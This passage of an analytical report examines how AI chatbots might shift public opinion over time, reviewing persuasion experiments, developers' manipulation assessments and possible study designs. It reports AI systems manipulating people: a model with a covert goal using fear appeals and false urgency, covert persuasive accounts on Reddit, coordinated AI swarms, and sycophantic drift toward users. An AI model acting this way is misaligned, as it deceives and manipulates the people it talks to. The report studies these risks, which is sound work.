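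Participants then chose three accounts to follow, and 70% of those who had a bot followed it at least once. The people the bot group followed also held more accurate beliefs than the people the control group followed (average errors of 1.55 and 2.02 on a scale from 0 to 4). Proma and colleagues take this as evidence that a bot can reshape a network around its own view. However, they left out the most accurate account each participant followed, which was the bot for those who followed it and the most accurate human for everyone else. This rule would make the people followed by the bot group look more accurate even if both groups had picked people at random. The evidence for an effect on beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence for an effect on the network.

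### Coordinated accounts and simulated crowds

Researchers worry about "swarms", groups of AI accounts that keep separate identities, share a goal, divide the work and adapt to what succeeds. A swarm could persuade people with arguments while also pressuring them with a false majority. There is no human evidence yet on a full swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) lists when coordinated artificial participation becomes influential as a question for future research. It proposes measuring the degree of coordination, since a human team that edits AI-written messages can look much like a swarm.

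The Zurich experiment on Reddit is the closest case among real users. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 accounts that posted more than 1,500 comments over four months, tailored to the age, sex, ethnicity and politics that users' histories suggested. The accounts' reported success rate doesn't show whether the thousands of people who may have read those threads also changed their views, or whether several accounts agreeing would have been more persuasive than one.

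Many papers on the subject have no human participants. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulates a social network in which every member is a language model. It compares operations whose agents share only a goal with others whose agents know their teammates or make decisions together. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also simulates opinion in groups. Results from simulated groups are not direct evidence of how human groups respond.

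Simulated people may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) asked 391 people for their views on subjects such as universal basic income, showed them three comments from peers, and asked again. Models given each participant's initial view, demographics and personality were poor at predicting that person's second answer. If a model can't reproduce how one person reacts to three comments, errors could multiply in a simulation where thousands of such reactions feed into each other. Simulations can suggest which forms of coordination to test, but they can't show how large a spillover effect is in people.

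### A shared lean

Cumulative influence doesn't need social spread if the shifts point the same way. Suppose a million people each talk to a chatbot that moves them in a random direction, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. About a third of them move by more than 5 points. If their shifts are independent, the typical error in the mean is:

5 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.005 points

If the chatbot also moves every user 0.5 points in one direction, that shift is a tenth of the standard deviation, too small to detect in one person's answers. But averaging doesn't shrink it, so the mean also moves by 0.5 points, a hundred times its typical random error. If ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 100, 0.5% of these people would cross the midpoint into support, or 5,000 people in a million and 500,000 in 100 million. If only a tenth of the population discussed the subject with the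 chatbot, the population average would move by 0.05 points.

Having several models helps less than one might expect. If each model's lean is independent, with a typical size of 0.5 points, the typical net lean depends on how users divide between them:

net lean = 0.5 × √(sum of the squared market shares)

If four models have equal shares of users, the net lean is 0.25 points. If one has 70% of users and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.36 points. If all the models lean the same way by 0.5 points, the net lean is 0.5 points, however many models there are.

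The best evidence on whether models push people in the same direction comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). In this experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, each from a different developer and none instructed to persuade, while a control group chatted about travel. The models had similar effects on participants' views. The effects differed significantly on only one of 12 topics, and that difference disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. Hewitt and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that different models' political biases are highly correlated.

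The study found no difference between models, but one may still exist. About 43 people were tested for each combination of model and topic, which is enough to detect a large gap between two models but far too few to detect a gap of half a point on a 0 to 100 scale. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that rival models would reliably cancel out each other's influence.

Influence in a common direction is not necessarily harmful. The researchers compared the models' effects with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts, discuss the issues in small groups, and give their views again. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models, while the control group showed no such relationship. The models may move people in the same direction partly because they provide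 the same relevant information. The reason doesn't change how the effects add up, but it matters a great deal to whether anyone should object to them.

Users don't reliably correct for an AI's bias, even when they know about it. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports on experiments in which an AI made slanted suggestions while people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Attitudes moved towards the slant whether it was liberal or conservative, and telling participants about the bias, before or after, did not reduce the effect. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes research in which about half of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but their views moved as much as those of people who didn't. These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which a message about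 ChatGPT's political bias cut persuasion by about a quarter. Perhaps people discount a model more when they think it favours the other party than when they think it is merely biased.

Heavy users are the most exposed to any lean that an AI's answers share, but they may also be harder to persuade. Across the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, while people who trusted AI changed them more. Because a frequent user can also trust AI, the average effect across participants may overstate or understate the effect on the heaviest users.

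### Opposing campaigns

Rival campaigns offset each other only as far as both their reach and their persuasiveness match:

net shift = reach of A × effect of A − reach of B × effect of B

If each side's chatbot moves the people it reaches by 10 points, but one reaches 1.7% of voters and the other 1.2%, the net shift is 0.05 points. In the Canadian election experiment, the effects were of similar size for both leading parties, so with equal reach they would have nearly cancelled out. The net shift then depends on which side has the money and organisation to reach more voters, as it does with advertising.

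Even when influence cancels out on average, the two sides' supporters can move further apart. Robb Willer's team at Stanford tested AI-written political messages and found that they reinforced people's existing beliefs. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Willer describes the persuasive effects as too small to destabilise society, but thinks campaigns that flood social media with such messages could deepen divisions.

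A developer's lean has no such natural opponent. A campaign can rebut a rival's advertisement after seeing it, but a half-point lean spread over thousands of ordinary answers gives an opponent no specific message to rebut.

### Influence in both directions

Chatbots also adapt to the people who use them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view on one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes. A control group read a static statement of the opposing case and could search the web. At the end, the researchers gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate its own agreement with the topic on the same scale the participant used.

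The model's rating moved by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, while participants' ratings changed by only 0.12 points more than the control group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average gap between person and model fell from 3.5 points to 1.7. In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap closed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did. When the model also had personal information about the participant, its rating moved by 1.46 points, though the difference from 1.2 could be due to chance.

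The evidence for the finding about the model is stronger than the evidence for the finding about people. The uncertainty range around the estimate of 0.12 extends to about 0.46 points, or 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as those in the main persuasion studies. It also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a participant who became more opposed counted the same as one who was persuaded. Because the control group had read the opposing case, the comparison measures only the additional effect of conversation.

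A model that drifts towards each user is a poor instrument for moving everyone the same way. It could still affect the population. Suppose a conversation moves a person by a fixed lean plus 2% of their distance from the midpoint:

shift = 0.5 + 0.02 × (initial rating − 50)

Someone at 80 moves up by 1.1 points, and someone at 20 moves down by 0.1. If the average rating is 50, the adaptive part cancels out and the average rises by 0.5. If the average is 60, it rises by 0.7, because more people are on the side the model reinforces. In both cases the spread of opinions grows by 2%. Adaptation to users can therefore strengthen an existing majority as well as divide people further.

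Hewitt and colleagues found some sign of such spreading. After conversations with the models, the standard deviation of participants' views rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. They suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a model may challenge people less than a neighbour with opposing views would. But the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group. It could also arise without sycophancy, because if views started with a standard deviation of 2.8, independent random changes with a standard deviation of 0.8 would raise it by the same 0.1. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which sycophancy should have widened, barely changed.

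Users' influence on a model normally ends with the conversation, because the next one starts from the same instructions and training. It can last if the chatbot stores information about the user, or if the developer trains later models on what users say and which answers they prefer. Through training, many users with similar views could shift a model's leaning towards their own, which would then affect its conversations with everyone else.

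## What current safety assessments of manipulation test

The tests that AI developers run before releasing a model would miss a half-point lean in a chatbot's answers. Developers look for severe harm that a single model could cause. One of the most detailed published tests, by Google DeepMind, measures people's views right after one conversation. OpenAI no longer tests for persuasion under its main safety framework.

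### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Under the first version, OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" on persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month OpenAI published version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which no longer includes persuasion as a category.

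Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. The last criterion alone would exclude most cumulative influence, because a shift of a tenth of a point a month does no obvious harm on any given day and people can still argue against it.

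OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and its work on labels that record where content came from. Such labels do little to limit a chatbot's influence on its own users, who already know they are talking to a machine.

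Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had not even kept persuasion as a "research category". The objection is fair, because OpenAI created research categories partly for dangers that nobody can yet measure rigorously.

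OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian law and European rules, does cover manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", for example through influence operations or election interference. OpenAI uses three capability tiers to make decisions about cyberattacks but sets none for manipulation, so no test result could show that a model had become too manipulative to release. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

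Cybersecurity is a tracked category with a capability level that can prompt a public announcement, while persuasion has no such level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion only the night before.

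Monitoring suits influence operations because a network of fake accounts is easier to recognise from the accounts' behaviour than from the model's capabilities. But a company that monitors conversations can see only what people type and read, not what they believe a month later. Looking for accounts that break the rules would also miss a slight lean in a model's ordinary answers, since no account has to break a rule for that to happen.

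### Google DeepMind's capability level

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding manipulation to the severe risks it assesses. Under the current version of the framework, 3.1, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

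The definition refers to a person's interactions with the model, in the plural, so it could cover months of conversations. But it belongs to the framework's section on misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, so it doesn't cover a lean that nobody intended.

Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they are substantially more capable. It also sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may soon reach the critical level. If a model crosses this threshold, the company analyses the risk more closely and draws up a response, which may be new safeguards or, if the critical level still seems distant, a higher alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level cannot be released externally without a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework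 gives no figure for the alert threshold or the critical level, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect on people's views would trigger action.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for significant but not severe harm from weapons and from models that might undermine human control, but not for harm from manipulation. It also cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation as a reason not to require costlier protection against model theft. Both companies thus treat slow harm as less urgent, although people may also take longer to notice it.

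*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls it an improvement overall but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This problem is worse for manipulation because the figures are missing.

### Measuring tactics and changed minds separately

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine experiments. Akbulut and colleagues ran the experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided information cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told the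 model in one version not to deceive people or invent information, and in another to use specific manipulative tactics.

The researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The tested model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

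The researchers defined persuasion differently depending on a participant's starting view. Participants who began on the opposite side from the model counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already agreed had to move at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of switching sides are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. On policy, 232 people switched and 276 did not after talking to the model with only a covert goal. Among those who read the cards, 174 switched and 379 did not:

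odds ratio = (232 ÷ 276) ÷ (174 ÷ 379) ≈ 1.83

A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation worked no better than the cards. With a ratio of 1.83, the share of people who switched rose from 31% to 46%, which is well short of doubling. The table gives the corresponding shares for all three subjects.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
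| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy topics, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic, but raised the share of people who changed their minds by only about 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether a safety test finds a large difference between the two versions therefore depends on whether it counts tactics or changed minds.

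On health, by contrast, the instructions clearly helped, and without them the model did no better than the cards. The health cards were focus-group reviews and persuaded more people than the cards on the other subjects, which partly explains why the model's advantage was smaller. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't show whether tactics caused the difference on health.

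Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other sources were associated with larger ones. But the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Tactics are also hard to count. The language model that counted them was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a difficult set. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a tactic rose to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Cheaper tests on simulated users may therefore greatly overstate how often a model manipulates real people, even if they rank its versions correctly.

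Participants could also act on their views by signing a petition or donating. After the policy conversations, about 40% of those who talked to the manipulative version agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. There was no clear difference in donations. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country does not reliably predict the effects of a worldwide release.

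Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation within a single session, and they acknowledge that studying individual conversations only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies. They chose to measure minor harms partly because many of them could add up to a large one, but their experiments do not test this assumption.

### Assessments by public bodies

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code under the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a framework based on the Code in which harmful manipulation is one of four main risks. The framework includes sections on monitoring after release, independent external assessors and serious incidents.

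Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. For example, the Act bans subliminal techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Frequent use of manipulative tactics would not by itself count as harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's account of how it follows the Code suggests that an assessment can continue after release. The company must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because the way people use the model has made it riskier. Evidence of cumulative influence could be such a reason. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It sees no need to if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, although cumulative influence can grow without such a change.

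The International AI Safety Report 2026 assesses published evidence, not particular models. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments, but that there is little systematic evidence of widespread or effective manipulation outside experiments. For example, only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated. They also warn that capability tests may overestimate or underestimate persuasive effects.

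Their table of seven representative experiments shows that most of this evidence comes from short interactions. The longest lasted 30 minutes, and the table mentions a later follow-up for only one experiment, the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs. In the 30-minute experiment, 108 people worked with long documents, and an AI that tried to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points, a kind of harm that an attitude scale would not measure.

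Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has tested other developers' models for persuasion and manipulation. Its tests measure shifts in the opinions of people or other models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 18 models and placed most of them in a "yellow" zone, where it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled release. None reached the "red" zone, which would call for suspending development or release.

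| Assessment | Unit | Time span | Real people | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model or agent, but not its persuasiveness | Mainly before release | None for persuasion | None for persuasion |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | A model and its use | Continues after release, with six-monthly reviews | Ordinary users, monitored | No level set for manipulation |
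| Google DeepMind | A model, tested in single conversations | One session | 10,101 participants | An alert threshold or critical level, without published figures |
| Shanghai AI Lab | A model, tested in dialogues | The dialogue | People or other models | Yellow or red zone |
| Bengio and colleagues | Published research | Mostly one session | Yes, in the studies reviewed | None |

### The disagreement over single-conversation tests

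Developers have good practical reasons to test single conversations before release. They update their models often, and one ordinary update made GPT-4o about a third more persuasive. By the time a year-long study ended, few people might still be using the model it tested. Developers can finish a one-session experiment before release and repeat it under the same conditions for the next model. Random assignment also lets them attribute the effect to the model rather than to the news or a rival's chatbot.

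A short test may also overestimate the risk. Kalla's covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, and most of the effect of open political conversations fades within months. A model that cannot persuade people who give it their full attention seems unlikely to persuade them much in passing.

The first objection to relying on such tests is that the model is told which side to argue for. Google DeepMind's experiments therefore measure what the model can do for someone who wants to manipulate people, but not which way it leans when nobody has told it to persuade. An experiment could test for that, but it would have to be very large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for the first rating, detecting a half-point shift four times out of five takes about 14,000 people per group. Google DeepMind had about 1,000 to 1,200 per group, depending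 on the subject.

Effects that several models share are a problem even for a perfect test of one model. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it may consider what other public models can already do, because a release adds less risk if equally capable models are available with few safeguards. Suppose four chatbots all move their users half a point in the same direction. If one developer withdrew its chatbot, its users would switch to the other three and average opinion would not change. Each developer could truthfully report that its own release made no difference, even though the four together had moved everyone half a point.

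Part of this disagreement is empirical. If the models that persuade most in one session also have the most influence after months of use, the short test is a good way to compare models, even if it can't predict the total effect. Some evidence supports this, since AI was more persuasive than human debaters and canvassers at first and still had a larger effect ten months later. But in the petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most signatures. Nobody has compared several models' rankings in a short test with their influence on the same issue after months of ordinary use. Larger experiments could also show how closely different models' leans agree.

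Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's makes anyone responsible for measuring the combined effect of several companies' models. Developers hold the conversation records and can give randomly chosen users a different version of a model, but they have a commercial interest in the result. A public institute could compare several companies' models, but would need the companies' cooperation or a legal right to their data. OpenAI's statement that persuasion needs societal solutions is partly a claim about responsibility, which no effect size could prove or disprove.

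People who agree on the size of a shift may still disagree about whether anyone should prevent it. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards against manipulation are likely to restrict useful educational and emotional support as well. Someone has to decide how much of that loss is acceptable, whether a developer or a regulator measures the shift.

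## Study designs that could measure cumulative influence

Researchers could test the weakest steps in the argument with five kinds of study. They could randomise how many persuasive conversations people have, how much people use chatbots, or which model they use. They could also randomise whole groups of acquaintances instead of individuals, or compare places that got a product earlier with places that got it later. All five would be expensive, mainly because an effect that matters across a population may be too small to detect in a sample of the usual size.

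### How many people a study needs

Eight weeks of covert persuasion in Kalla's field experiment shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Suppose researchers want 80% power to detect an effect of that size, meaning that they would detect it in four out of five such studies. If they also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, each arm of the study needs this many people:

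n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect, and R² is the share of the variance in final ratings that people's baseline answers explain. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.034 and no baseline answers, n is about 13,600. If baseline answers explain 70% of the variance, n falls to about 4,100. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

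Whether 70% is realistic depends on how long the study lasts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* based its sample size on 45%, which would mean about 7,500 people per arm here. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, ratings before and after a single session correlated at 0.94, so the earlier rating explained 88% of the variance. But opinions drift more over a year. Researchers can recover some precision by asking several questions on each issue and surveying everyone twice before the study begins.

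Studies that follow people over time also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and only 439 of them (37%) responded again about a year later. At that rate, a study would have to recruit about 11,000 people per arm to finish with 4,100. If it retained 69%, the share Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted after a median of ten months, it would need about 5,900.

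### The number and spacing of conversations

The most direct way to test whether effects last and add up is to randomise how many persuasive conversations each person in a panel has and how far apart they are. The long trials so far fixed both the number and the spacing. Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled a conversation every other day and Shi and colleagues one every day, so neither trial could compare twelve conversations with one, or twelve in a month with twelve in a year.

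Such a panel would estimate how much each further conversation adds and how much of the total remains after the conversations stop. The amount that remains distinguishes the forecasts much better than the amount each conversation adds. Six months after twelve monthly conversations, the accumulation model above gives a shift of almost zero, 5 points or 17 points, depending on how effects fade. Researchers could tell 5 points from 17 with fewer than a hundred people per arm. Even if each conversation left only 0.3 points behind, twelve would leave 3.6, which a study with about 950 people per arm could detect without baseline measures. Long follow-up is therefore more important than a very large sample for a panel of open conversations.

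People will skip sessions, and those who dislike the chatbot will skip more. Researchers therefore need to compare people by how many sessions they were assigned, even if that dilutes the estimated effect. Comparing them by how many they completed would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the people who finish every session were probably easier to persuade from the start. Researchers also need to survey every group on the same schedule, since rating the same policy many times may make people's answers harder to change.

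Participants will also talk to other chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, checked for this by adding participants' reported AI use to its statistical models, which did not change whether any difference between its conditions was significant at the 5% level. Random assignment already spreads outside use evenly across the arms, so the larger danger is that outside use shrinks the measured effect, because someone who hears the same arguments elsewhere has less left to learn from the study's chatbot. A panel also can't measure how many people would have such conversations on their own, because it pays participants to have conversations they might never have started.

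### Encouraging or withdrawing ordinary use

Researchers can study the effects of chatbots in everyday use by changing how much people use them. An encouragement design gives a random half of the sample a free subscription or regular reminders, while a withdrawal design pays a random half to stop. Both designs account for reach, because the political content is whatever comes up in ordinary use, and both compare using the chatbot with what people would do without it.

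Not everyone responds to encouragement, so researchers divide the difference in views by the difference in use:

effect on people who changed their use = difference in average view ÷ difference in share using the chatbot

If a free subscription raises regular use from 40% to 60% and the average view moves by 0.1 points, the effect on the people who became regular users because of it is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 points. This assumes that the subscription changes views only through use. Because only a fifth of the group changes its use, the study also needs a much larger sample. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations on that fifth is only 0.0068 across the whole group. Detecting that would take about 340,000 people per arm, or about 100,000 with good baseline measures. Only a company that can encourage its own users at almost no cost is likely to run a study that large.

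Paying people to stop changes behaviour more reliably. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Researchers paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and the rest to do so for one week. Deactivation had little or no effect on political views, dislike of the other party or beliefs about election fraud. Without baseline measures, the Facebook comparison would have had 80% power only for effects of about 0.045 standard deviations or more, even with almost 20,000 people. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, 2025) reports effects of about that size, with improvements of 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram on an index of happiness, depression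 and anxiety.

A null result like this one does not rule out an effect from years of use, as a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

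Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on current issues to the right by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost. Switching it off changed little. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Someone who stopped using a chatbot after two years might likewise keep the newsletters it recommended, the habits it encouraged and the opinions it helped form. An experiment that takes the chatbot away estimates what the next few weeks of use would have added, which can be close to zero even if the earlier years had a large effect.

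In the seven-week X experiment, the researchers found no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift. A two-month study of AI influence could also miss such a shift.

### Assigning a default model or its leaning

Whether many small shifts point the same way depends on the model, so an experiment suited to this question would randomise which model people use. Participants would ask their ordinary questions through a study app, which would send each person's messages to one of several models, or to one model instructed to lean slightly in one direction. Researchers would then estimate how far views diverge between people who asked similar questions and got different answers.

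A study that compared two commercial models would miss any political lean they share. Adding a deliberately balanced model to the comparison helps, although someone has to decide what counts as balanced, and people with different politics won't agree.

Researchers can instruct a model to lean in either direction. If half the participants get a lean one way and half the other, the gap between them is twice the effect of either lean, so the study needs a quarter of the sample required to compare one lean with none. For a half-point effect, this would cut the requirement from about 14,000 people per group to about 3,500. The opposing leans also keep the study as a whole from pushing opinion in one direction. Researchers could save more money by exaggerating the lean and assuming that a quarter of the lean has a quarter of the effect. But that assumption could fail if people notice an exaggerated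 lean and resist it, or if an ordinary lean is too faint to have any effect.

A related method removes one kind of content and leaves the rest of the product alone. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, randomly stopped showing political advertisements to some users before the 2020 election. They found at most a minimal effect. Their research brief for the Cato Institute reports that $1,000 of extra spending yielded no more than 30 net votes. An AI study that finds "no significant effect" should likewise report the largest effect consistent with its data. Researchers could apply the same method to a chatbot by having it decline political questions from a random set of users, although this would withhold answers some of them need.

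### Randomising groups before individuals

None of these designs measures spillover properly, because participants' friends are not in the study. Two-stage randomisation includes them by recruiting existing groups, such as villages, workplaces or student halls. Researchers first randomise what share of each group will talk to the persuasive chatbot, for example none, a fifth or a half, and then randomise which members will do so.

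Varying the share of people treated in each group gives three estimates. The difference between treated and untreated members of the same group measures the direct effect at that share. The difference between untreated members and people in groups where nobody was treated measures the spillover. The difference in average views between whole groups measures the total effect, which comes closest to cumulative influence. Researchers can also test whether persuaded people keep their new view longer when more of their friends have heard the same case.

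Members of a group resemble each other and live through the same local events, so the tenth person surveyed in a village adds less information than the first person surveyed in another village. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0.02, an illustrative value, groups of 50 almost double the requirement for an effect of 0.034, from 13,600 people per arm to about 27,000. Surveying more people per group soon stops helping. With that ρ and no baseline measures, a study needs at least 272 groups per arm, however large they are. The Ugandan study of attitudes to refugees, which traced spillover through social ties, covered four villages.

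Influence also spreads outside the groups being studied. A student talks to parents and old school friends as well as to people in the same hall, so some influence goes unmeasured and some reaches the control groups. Both make spillover look smaller than it is. Remote villages would have less of this problem, but chatbot users there may be few and unusual.

### Fox News as a natural experiment

If nobody will fund an experiment on whole towns, a company's uneven expansion may serve as a natural experiment. The best-known precedent in political media is Fox News, a conservative cable channel that started in October 1996 and was available in about a fifth of American towns with cable by November 2000. Whether a town had it depended largely on when its cable company had reached a deal with the channel, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna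 and Kaplan compared votes in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it than in towns that didn't.

The comparison would be misleading if Fox News had gone first to towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked for this with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. Whether a town had the channel in 2000 did not predict how its vote had changed between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races that the channel barely covered, which suggests a general shift in outlook and not just a response to coverage of one candidate.

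To get from towns to viewers, they calculated a persuasion rate, the share of viewers not already voting Republican whom the channel convinced to do so:

persuasion rate = (v₁ − v₀) ÷ (e₁ − e₀) × (t₁ × t₀) ÷ d

Here v is the Republican vote share, e is the share of residents who watch the channel, and t is turnout, with 1 for towns that had the channel and 0 for towns that did not. The share of adults who voted Democratic is d. The last part of the formula allows for the fact that converting a Democrat also costs the Democrats a vote, while converting a non-voter doesn't. With turnout at 0.560 and d at 0.306, that part is about 1.02, so it hardly matters. In one version of the analysis, the vote differed by 0.42 percentage points and the audience by 12.71:

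1.02 × 0.0042 ÷ 0.1271 ≈ 0.034

About 3.4% of those viewers changed their vote. Another version of the estimate, which compares towns within the same county, gives about 8%. Both figures count anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour raises the range to 11% to 28%. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing who was really watching, and an AI company's logs could show who was really using its system.

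This design is especially useful for studying cumulative influence because the vote reflects the combined effect of viewers choosing the channel, watching it for years, giving up other news to do so and talking to their neighbours. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, which counts against the idea that viewers would learn to discount the channel's slant, although a growing audience could also explain why it persisted. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect in 2000 with a new dataset and found that it had grown by 2008, as more people watched and the channel moved further to the right.

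This strength also makes the result hard to explain, because the design cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of conversation between neighbours. The result is also fragile, as an earlier draft of DellaVigna and Kaplan's paper had found no effect. Nor is it very precise. Even with more than 8,000 towns, the 95% margin of error for the Senate result was about half a percentage point either way, too wide to detect a chatbot that moved votes by a tenth of a point.

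AI products are also harder to study this way because a handful of developers release them to whole countries on a single day. Cable companies made many separate local decisions, and DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated their margins of error by company because one company's choice covered many towns. By the same reasoning, twenty countries that get a chatbot in two waves provide closer to two independent observations than to twenty, and the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

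Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2026), in *Blameocracy*, addressed a similar problem with Twitter, which was available everywhere from the start. People linked to a 2007 festival adopted Twitter early, and this partly accidental head start left some American counties with more users than others. The researchers tested whether those counties donated more to a politician in months when the politician's tweets blamed opponents more. When blame rose by one standard deviation, donations rose by about 2.6% in an average county. For AI, researchers could compare places with high and low chatbot use before and after an update changed how a model answers political questions. They would need good local data on use, and an update that changed the model's political answers without changing much else.

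### Outcomes besides agreement

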